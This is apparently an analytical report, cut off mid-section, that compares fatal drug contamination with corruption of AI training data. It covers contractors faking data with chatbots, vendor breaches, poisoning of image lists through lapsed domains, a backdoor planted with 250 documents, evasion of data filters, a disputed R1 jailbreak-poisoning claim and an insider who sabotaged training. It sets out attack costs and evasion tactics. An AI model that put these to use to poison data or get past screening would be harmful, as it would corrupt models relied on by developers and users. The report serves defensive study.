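In Indonesia, a trader relabelled drums of industrial ethylene glycol as propylene glycol. Prosecutors said that two of the lots that reached one syrup maker, Afi Farma, were more than 90% ethylene glycol. Almost any proper identity test would have exposed this material, which nobody had designed to pass one. Afi Farma's lawyer argued that the country's drug regulator had not required such rigorous testing of ingredients. A court nevertheless sentenced the company's chief executive and three other staff to two years in prison.

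The Gambian case was more contested. Laboratories working for the World Health Organization found both poisons in four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company. India's government said its own tests of samples from the same batches had found neither, and Maiden denied wrongdoing. Gambia had no laboratory that could check imported medicines, so it depended on controls in the exporting country.

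India responded in 2023 by requiring a government-approved laboratory to test cough syrups before export. The rule did not cover syrups for sale in India. Two years later, children in the state of Madhya Pradesh died after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made in the state of Tamil Nadu. A state laboratory found 48.6% diethylene glycol in one batch, nearly 500 times the usual limit. *India Mourns as 14 Children Fall Victim to Toxic Cough Syrup* (Tomas, 2025) reported at least 14 deaths by early October. *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (Hindustan Times, 2026) later put the count at 26.

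Prosecutors have pursued people at both ends of the supply chain. Pahwa (2026) reports in *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* that a court granted bail to the owner of a firm that supplied diethylene glycol and to a medical representative who sold the syrup. India's Supreme Court refused bail to a paediatrician accused of continuing to prescribe Coldrif. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) investigated three Indian drug companies and found a pattern of regulatory failures, legal loopholes and delays in holding anyone responsible.

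In June 2026 India restricted the sale of cough syrups to licensed pharmacies, a change aimed especially at villages (Ensegundos.do, *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños*, 2026). This may reduce how many children take these syrups and could make a bad batch easier to recall. But a pharmacist can't detect diethylene glycol in a sealed bottle any more than a shopkeeper can. The manufacturer could have found it by testing the solvent before mixing the syrup.

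## Contractors who made up training data

AI developers buy much of their post-training data from vendors, just as generic drug makers buy bioequivalence studies from contract laboratories. The vendors recruit people to write example answers, rate a chatbot's replies or solve problems in their own field. These workers usually work at home and are paid by the task or by the hour. They can often earn more by pasting in a chatbot's answer than by writing their own, so fabrication by contractors is the form of training data corruption most like data fraud in the drug industry.

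### How vendors produce and check the data

Suppose a developer wants its model to answer medical questions better. A doctor hired by the vendor might write a question and an ideal answer, or read two of the model's answers and say which is better and why. A second contractor, the reviewer, checks some of the work and can reject it. The vendor delivers the work that wasn't rejected, and the developer trains the model on it.

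Producing training data can take large numbers of examples and workers. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the case of a model learning to write autopsy reports, which first requires people to sort and annotate thousands of them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that one OpenAI project can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them read real ChatGPT conversations and mark replies that flatter the user too much.

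The developer is paying for a person's judgment. If a chatbot supplied it, the record is false even when the answer is good.

### How often crowd workers use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, and got 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. To judge whether a person or ChatGPT had written each summary, they built a classifier from 128 summaries that people wrote for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote.

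The classifier labelled 46% of the new summaries as machine-written at the usual cut-off and 33% at a stricter one. Keystroke logs supported these labels. Workers had pasted text in all 15 summaries flagged at the stricter cut-off, and the classifier labelled all five summaries that were typed from start to finish as human. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The task also made using a chatbot unusually tempting, because summarising is tedious and a chatbot does it easily.

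The researchers then moved to Prolific, a marketplace aimed at academics, and estimated that about a third of 168 workers there had used a chatbot (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). The machine-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but were much more like one another. A buyer who checks only quality might therefore prefer the machine-written ones and lose the variety it was paying people for.

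In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two marketplaces, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). AI vendors' contractors often earn more than these workers and work under supervision, so neither figure is a good estimate of the rate in commercial training data.

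Researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers often aren't sure what to do when the answers come from a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 people who had collected such answers, 38 of them to train machine learning models. Forty-four had noticed chatbot answers. Most of the 44 threw these out, but six kept them in the data without any special treatment.

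### Spam in Google's data and firings on OpenAI's projects

In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents from Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, about "Bulba Experts", a program to train Google's models. The program was supposed to employ specialists. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's summary of the investigation, reports that contributors flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and GPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024.

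A former manager who approved contributors' work told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. The manager's team once received 800 spammers in one go and didn't have the staff to track them down. Many spammers got paid, and some that Scale had caught came back by disguising their location.

Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything went to customers. The documents don't show whether the safeguards worked, because a company that was catching spammers would also write memos about them. To find out how much spam reached Google, somebody would have to examine the data Scale delivered.

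More recently, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of them called it the surest way to be thrown out. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that vendors catch some people, but nobody has published how many they miss.

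### Planted questions

A vendor can mix in tasks whose answers it already knows, such as a pair of replies where one has an obvious arithmetic error. The worker can't tell which tasks these are.

Suppose the vendor plants 5% of tasks at random and a worker fakes 20%. The chance that any one task is both planted and fake is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If the vendor catches every fake on a planted task, the worker has a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of completing 200 tasks without being caught. So the vendor has about an 87% chance of catching the worker at least once.

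The worker will also have submitted about 40 fakes among those 200 tasks. Each fake has a one-in-twenty chance of landing on a planted task, so on average 19 get through before the vendor catches one, no matter how rarely the worker cheats. The vendor can remove these fakes later only if it recorded who did each task.

Honest people make mistakes too. A careful worker who gets 5% of planted questions wrong has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten, so a vendor that fires people for a single miss will lose a lot of good staff. If it waits for a second miss, it wrongly fires about 9% of careful workers and catches about 73% of the fakers, assuming that fakers also have a 5% error rate on the tasks they do properly.

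The arithmetic also works only if fake answers are wrong. A worker who pastes every question into a good chatbot may pass most of the planted questions. Xu and Malkin tried their survey's comprehension question on three commercial chatbots, and all three got it right. Suspected chatbot users still did worse on it than other people, perhaps because they used the chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.

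### Agreement and duplicates

Many rating tasks have no right answer, so the vendor can't check workers by planting questions with known answers. It can instead give the same task to several workers and look for one who keeps disagreeing with the rest. But honest people also disagree a lot about matters of taste. When two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study rated how detailed the survey answers were, their agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

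Two workers who use the same chatbot will probably agree with each other, so a check that compares workers' answers may flag an honest third worker instead.

Software can also compare workers' texts, much as FDA compared volunteers' blood curves. This catches straightforward copying, and Veselovsky and colleagues removed two duplicates from their 48 original summaries. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot answers, 14 told Velutharambath and colleagues that close similarity between workers' answers was one of the signs. But chatbots reword their answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, vocabulary overlap averaged 12.5% between two suspected chatbot answers and 9.9% between other people's answers, a gap far too small to show that any particular worker used a chatbot.

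### Timing and keystrokes

Reviewers on OpenAI's projects watch for people who finish very quickly, and 28 of the 44 researchers did the same. Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower than other people, though the difference could be due to chance. A speed check would have missed many of them.

Keystroke records worked better. Nearly a third of respondents copied or pasted something, often innocently, so Xu and Malkin looked for specific patterns, such as copying a question and then pasting at least ten words from elsewhere. They flagged 46 of 199 people based on these patterns and respondents' own admissions. The table compares those 46 with the rest.

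| Possible sign of a chatbot | 46 suspected users | 153 others |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to the comprehension question | 33% | 9% |
| More than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41% | 6% |
| A scientist as ideal dinner guest | 35% | Under 1% |
| Median time taken | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody knows for certain who used a chatbot. Also, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so some of the signs may just reflect differences between the two marketplaces.

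Blocking copy and paste makes cheating harder but also removes the best evidence of it. In a Prolific experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues cut estimated chatbot use from 28% to 16% by telling people not to use one and showing them the text as an image. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of respondents still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29% gave one-word or irrelevant answers. There was no keystroke data for 14%, possibly because they had switched off the logging. Missing data like this is worth investigating, as with the missing notebooks at Able.

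Some vendors monitor the worker's whole computer. Futurism reports that Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software and that the company has caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that plaintiffs are suing Mercor over this kind of monitoring and allege that the company shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims.

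### Detectors and human reviewers

Off-the-shelf detectors of machine-written text have performed poorly. In 2023, GPTZero identified six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had produced with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's detector identified only 26% of AI-written texts. Veselovsky's team also built a custom classifier that was about 99% accurate in tests, but it was designed for one task and one chatbot.

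Scale's supervisors were told to use a detector called ZeroGPT on the Google work. The instructions that Cox obtained from an OpenAI project forbid reviewers to use any detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work, including repeated words and heavy use of dashes.

Human judgment isn't much more reliable. The two raters in Xu and Malkin's study judged 11 of the 46 suspects genuine and suspected six people whom the other evidence had cleared. Most of the people whose answers they read weren't trying to hide anything.

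The OpenAI project's reviewers also may not tell workers what made them look suspicious, since that would help others cheat undetected. This is sensible, but it prevents an innocent worker from rebutting the evidence. FDA at least showed Panexcell and Synchron its analysis and let them reply.

Asking workers whether they used a chatbot takes little effort, but it catches few of those who are careful to hide it. In the 720-person experiment, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it.

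### Identity checks

Vendors ask new workers for identity documents, a phone number and tax details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people get around these checks through a black market in accounts for Outlier, a company owned by Scale. Someone in a high-wage country passes the checks, then sells the account or splits the pay with whoever does the work. The buyer hides their location by routing traffic through a home internet connection in the right country.

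One trader told the reporters he prepared ten such accounts for work every day. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his and that he couldn't work out how it had spotted them. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

As with a shared password in a laboratory, the vendor knows which account did the work but not which person.

Closely related network addresses may indicate that people are working together, though colleagues in one office would also have them. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of Xu and Malkin's baseline respondents had such addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

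### A worker who wants to do harm

All these checks target someone who wants to be paid for less work. Cox also interviewed a contractor who had trained models for several companies and sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage them. At other times the contractor wasn't concentrating and chose at random. Planted questions should catch such crude sabotage as easily as they catch laziness.

A more careful attacker might write every answer personally, at a normal speed and under a real name, but alter the answers to 4 of 200 tasks so that the model recommends a particular company's software. If the vendor plants 5% of tasks, the chance that at least one of those four is planted is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Even then, one wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The chance is zero if the attacker can recognise the planted tasks or if the vendor plants none about software.

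Having three people rate each task and taking the majority view is a better defence, because an attacker needs two of the three votes, but someone with many accounts can sometimes get both. If an attacker controls 40 accounts out of 1,000 and the vendor assigns tasks at random, the attacker will hold at least two votes on about one task in 200, or nearly 500 in a set of 100,000 tasks. Majority voting usually can't protect written answers, because most have only one author.

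If something else exposed the attacker, the auditable data records that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would let the developer find everything that person contributed and retrain without it.

### Security failures at the vendors

An outsider can also access the data after honest workers have finished it. In 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code stole login credentials, and developers removed it within hours. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected.

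A gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. Reports that the data included customers' datasets were unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with the company. A lawsuit described by The Next Web (2026) alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

All of this concerns theft, and there is no public evidence that anyone changed training data. But stolen credentials that let an intruder read a database sometimes also let the intruder change it. To rule out tampering, Mercor's investigators would need logs that the intruder couldn't edit, or an earlier copy of the data to compare with the current one.

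Scale AI managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Business Insider discovered this and reviewed 85 documents containing instructions, training data and other project material. Some of the files were editable.

An outsider who rewrote the instructions for a rating project could have skewed the work of every honest person on it. A buyer can detect later changes to the data by storing a hash of each batch when a reviewer approves it. The hashes would not have exposed altered instructions, because the workers would have followed them before anyone computed a hash.

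## Poisoned web data: what hashes stop and what filters miss

A developer that buys training data can question the vendor, but most pre-training data comes from web pages whose owners have no contract with the developer and may not know that it copied their pages. If an attacker changes a page after a dataset's maintainer has listed it, a hash will expose the change. But if the page was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it, the hash will match, and the developer can find the problem only by examining the text.

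### Links that change after somebody lists them

Many image datasets contain only a web address and a caption for each image, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from the original sites. Publishing copies of the images would take several hundred terabytes for the largest datasets and could breach copyright or privacy.

The pictures at the listed web addresses can change even though the list stays the same. A domain name's holder has to keep paying a renewal fee, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register the name and put a different picture at the old address.

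*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could have controlled in this way. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images from a list of about 400 million compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Earlier experiments had poisoned image models by altering a similar share of their data. The table gives the minimum share that $1,000 would have bought in some of the ten datasets and in OBELISC, a later one.

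| Dataset | Released | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, added in a later version |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Only a type that tolerates small changes |
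| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |

Older lists generally contain more lapsed domains, but a new list can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had lapsed by the day it was released.

To see whether anyone still downloaded from these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time.

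The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. One domain in Conceptual Captions 3M looked suspicious, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

### What the hash check costs

To prevent swaps, the maintainer publishes a hash of each image next to its address, and the user's software discards any download whose hash doesn't match. An attacker has no practical way to make a different image with the same hash, so the check stops the attack, provided the image was sound when the maintainer hashed it.

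LAION (2024) reports that it computed the hashes for LAION-5B, its largest list, in March 2023, after releasing the list. If LAION computed them from a fresh download, a picture that somebody had swapped before that download would have received a valid hash.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added hashes to six datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M, its larger successor and four of LAION's lists. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their findings still had no hashes. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION's 2024 revision of its largest list pairs each address with a hash.

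Publishing hashes achieves nothing if nobody checks downloads against them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset verified them. Similarly, Able had an audit trail that nobody checked.

The researchers added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is off by default, according to the program's documentation page on PyPI, *img2dataset*. Unless the user turns it on, the program computes and saves a hash of every picture but doesn't compare it with anything.

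Users have a good reason to leave the hash check off. The researchers compared the original pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched. The check would have thrown away the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what was available. Nearly all of those were probably harmless, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures.

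A perceptual hash, the type published with COYO-700M, barely changes when a picture changes slightly, so checking it would keep most pictures with harmless changes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Maintainers who have the storage and the legal rights can avoid choosing between losing harmless pictures and admitting poisoned ones by distributing the pictures themselves.

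Text datasets more often work that way. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, and Wikipedia both publish periodic copies of the pages they hold. Everyone who downloads a copy gets the same files, but those files preserve whatever was on each page when it was archived. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the page is archived stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, without defences such as blocking the attacker's account, an attacker could have got bad edits into the archived copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

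One proposal is for Wikipedia to hold back each copy of its articles before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Drug plants similarly quarantine ingredients so that problems can be found before use. The delay would work for Wikipedia because people check its articles, but most of the web has no such reviewers.

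### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model during pre-training. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the experiment, which trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), that would be 260 million tokens.

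The team trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, it also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. It ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

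The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. An attacker would gain little from this, but it is easy to measure. The researchers gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random words. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

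With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share of poisoned text had little effect on the outcome. A larger model sees each poisoned document among many more clean ones, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out.

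Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model so that a trigger would switch it from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. In those experiments, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

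A hash check would pass all 250 documents, because nobody changed them after the crawler collected them.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The largest models in use have far more than 13 billion parameters. The team also didn't put its pre-trained models through post-training, which might weaken a backdoor. When the team trained the English-to-German model on more clean text, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in.

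Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that behaviour planted in pre-training survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and survived more strongly in the larger ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, though the comparison rests on only a few runs.

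Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues got a more reassuring result in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the highest dose, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After training on sample instructions, that gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three, though smaller models kept more of the bias.

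These findings don't necessarily conflict. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger. Post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, so it could easily weaken or remove such a preference. Clean post-training data is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so it may leave the triggered behaviour mostly intact. The studies also used different models and training methods, which could explain some of the difference.

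None of these experiments used a frontier-size model. The number of poisoned documents needed probably would not stay at exactly 250 for a model hundreds of times larger, but there is no good reason to assume that it rises in proportion to the training data.

### Too few to find by sampling

Suppose 250 of a developer's 100 billion documents are poisoned. If its staff read a million documents chosen at random, they can expect to find 250 × 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.0025 poisoned ones, which means they have about a 0.25% chance of finding even one. At a minute per document, the reading would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

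To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, an inspector needs to check about 3 divided by the share of items that are bad. If 1% of the tablets in a batch are defective, that means testing about 300. Here one document in 400 million is bad, so the developer would have to read about 1.2 billion documents, which would take 10,000 people one year.

By the same rule, if the staff read a million documents and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about three documents in a million are bad. At that rate, the whole collection could still contain 300,000 bad documents.

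All of this assumes that a reader would recognise a poisoned document. Most people would notice a page of gibberish, but they might miss a false claim in a plausible article.

A drug maker tests only samples because testing destroys them, but a developer can use software to inspect all of its training data. If a small model could read a million tokens for five cents, it could read 100 trillion for $5 million. A leading developer could afford that, but making the inspection accurate is harder.

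### How good a filter has to be

Banerjee and Aarne give an example that starts with 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. One poisoned document in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to place a thousand times as much poisoned text. The table shows this amount for several filters.

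| Share of poisoned text caught | Documents the attacker must place | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average length, 1,680 tokens, which would raise the 287 million tokens to 420 million. With either figure, an attacker facing a filter that misses only one poisoned document in a thousand would still need to supply only a tiny share of the data.

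The filter still helps, because placing 250,000 documents is much more work than placing 250, and website moderators are more likely to notice it. The example also assumes that the 250-document result holds for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

A 99.9% catch rate is probably optimistic, because many of the filters developers use are not designed to detect attacks. Graf and colleagues tested the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. They took saved copies of web pages, replaced readers' comments with planted text and ran the pages through the filters. The filters kept 5.5% of these pages, compared with 7.2% when the original comments were left in place. They were therefore removing pages mostly for their length, language or quality, and hardly distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones.

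Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments would reach the finished dataset from about 0.13% of web pages, after allowing for pages without comments and text lost along the way. By comparison, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate comes from one set of filters and simulated comments, so it might be quite different for a commercial developer. Attackers couldn't use advertisements in the same way, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

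Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed strange strings of characters but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

Banerjee and Aarne also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that produced poisoned data which passed screening. A filter's catch rate on one kind of poisoned text may therefore be a poor predictor of its catch rate on another. The calculation in the table assumes every document has the same chance of getting through, but an attacker who can run their own copy of the filter can keep only the documents that pass.

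For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret and split knowledge of them between teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the work and could make the filters worse. Developers who publish their data and methods so that others can check them also can't keep their filters secret.

### What false alarms cost

A developer could use a stricter filter, but it would remove more harmless text. Suppose it flags one harmless document in a thousand. Among 100 billion documents, it will flag about 100 million harmless ones and at most 250 bad ones. At most about one flagged document in 400,000 would be bad, so the developer can't realistically have people review them and has to either delete all 100 million or let them all through.

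Losing 0.1% of the text to a filter's mistakes can do harm, even though deleting the same amount at random would hardly matter, because the mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of text. A filter that looks for hidden commands or odd strings will probably remove a lot of source code, technical manuals and articles about computer security, which the developer wants its model to learn from. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even fairly good filters will make the model less capable, and that many methods with high catch rates in the laboratory flag too much harmless text to be practical on trillions of tokens.

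The hash check on Conceptual Captions 3M discarded a far larger share of harmless material, 62%, but it stopped every swapped picture. A strict text filter does not guarantee complete protection.

### Testing the filter with planted samples

A developer can test its filter by planting documents the filter should remove. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this mainly as a way to detect tampering, which may have occurred if known bad samples start getting through. Data vendors' planted questions work in much the same way.

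A small number of planted samples can reveal serious damage to a filter. Suppose an insider weakens a filter so that it catches 90% of poisoned documents instead of 99.9%. The chance that it catches all 50 planted samples is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An undamaged filter would miss at least one about 5% of the time, so a single miss is a reason to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

Confirming a higher catch rate takes more planted samples. By the same rule as before, a filter must catch all of about 3,000 planted samples before a developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.9% of poisoned text. Catching all of 300 would support a claim of only 99%, and an attacker needs to place only a tenth as much text to get the same amount past a 99% filter as past a 99.9% one.

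The people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which poisoned documents were planted to test it, or a dishonest maintainer could make it catch those and let others through. The developer also has to keep a list of the planted documents and delete any that get through before training starts, or it will poison its own model. Hashes let software find every exact copy.

Planted samples only test a filter against attacks that somebody has thought of. For example, the old clotting test for heparin would have caught every diluted sample but still passed the contaminated lots.

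### How solid is the DeepSeek R1 case?

Relying on a blog post, Banerjee and Aarne present DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that attackers are already poisoning training data. In that post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. The prompt worked when R1 had no live access to the internet, so they conclude that R1 learned the behaviour from Pliny's public code repository during training.

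That conclusion goes further than the evidence. R1 may have learned who Pliny is from news articles or social media, and then complied with the request. It might also have complied with similar prompts that named somebody else. Figueroa and Pliny don't report checking DeepSeek's training data or comparing R1 with a model trained before the repository existed. Pliny also had an interest in the result, because the repository that had supposedly changed a famous model was Pliny's own.

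The Stack, a technology news site, covered a similar claim about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny said the model's search tool had picked up text planted online months earlier. A researcher at the security company Cato Networks classed this as prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a page it reads while answering, even if its training data doesn't contain them. He added that the same text could poison a model trained on it.

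R1 may well have trained on Pliny's repository, since developers collect public code in bulk, but nobody has shown publicly that the repository caused the behaviour. DeepSeek could search its training data for the repository. If it is there, the company could train two small models, one with the repository and one without, and try the prompt on both. Until someone runs a test like this, the case is better described as a plausible report than as a confirmed attack.

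### What provenance records are still good for

Provenance records can help before training starts. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments differently from the main text of a page, and being more suspicious of pages where anyone can post without an account. A developer can do this only if it records where each piece of text came from. The drawback is that some of the most useful text on the web, such as answers on technical forums, also comes from strangers.

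Records also make sampling more practical. A developer might suspect that the 250 bad documents all came from one group of websites that supplied 10 million documents. If so, one in 40,000 of those is bad, and reading about 120,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling from the whole collection would require reading about 1.2 billion documents for the same chance.

Records can help after somebody finds a problem in a dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, which LAION's filters had missed. LAION withdrew the dataset, then compared its own hashes with about 16 million from child-protection organisations and a shorter list from the Stanford researcher. It removed 2,236 matching links without anyone at LAION having to open the images.

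LAION had computed those hashes because Carlini and colleagues had warned about swapped pictures. The hashes ended up helping with material that may have been bad from the beginning, but only because other organisations had already identified it. A developer looking for poisoned text has no comparable list of known material.

As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had both a high score from an automatic safety filter and suspicious keywords. That was roughly 29,000 times the number of hash matches. LAION couldn't retrieve copies of the old list that people had already downloaded, so it urged them to switch to the new version, or to compare the two lists and delete whatever was missing from the new one.

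With a language model, the search would probably start from the model's behaviour. Suppose users notice that a certain phrase makes the model write gibberish. The developer can search the training data for that phrase, find the poisoned documents, see which websites they came from and check everything else from those sites. Banerjee and Aarne think finding the data behind a known bad behaviour is easier than finding every kind of poison in advance. The search is harder if the documents never contain the phrase, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples are still immature.

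Deleting the poisoned documents doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. The safest remedy is to retrain it from scratch without them, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned document would save very little, because if 250 of them are scattered at random, the first appears on average about 0.4% of the way through training.

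A later checkpoint might be good enough. A quarter of the way through, the model would have seen only about 60 of the 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. The developer could resume from there with clean data and save a quarter of the cost, if it had logged which data it used and when. This is risky because a different backdoor might need fewer documents than the one they tested.

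A tester can now check whether the repair worked by reading the trigger in the documents and trying it on the retrained model. This test would not reveal other documents that the attacker may have planted with a different trigger.

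## ByteDance, 2024: an insider's interference with training runs, and what run records can prove

A developer can filter its data well and still get a bad model if someone with access to its computers interferes with the training. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 for this kind of interference. Tian admits stopping a colleague's training jobs. Former colleagues accuse him of far more, including secretly changing shared software for months, but no court is known to have ruled on their account.

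### What ByteDance confirmed and what it disputed

The story came out in posts on Chinese social media in October 2024, and ByteDance responded with a public statement. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company confirmed dismissing an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern worked on the company's advertising technology team. ByteDance said the interference had not harmed its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

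The posts claimed that the intern disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 advanced processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called this exaggerated. Fortune's headline put the damage at $10 million, and *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) traces that figure to social media. ByteDance later sued for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. That is probably a better guide to the loss, since a company has little reason to claim less than it thinks it can prove.

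Insurance Journal (2024) describes the case as an attack on the training of large language models. This description doesn't fit ByteDance's statement, and the two projects the former colleagues name were for generating images and video.

### Two versions of the interference

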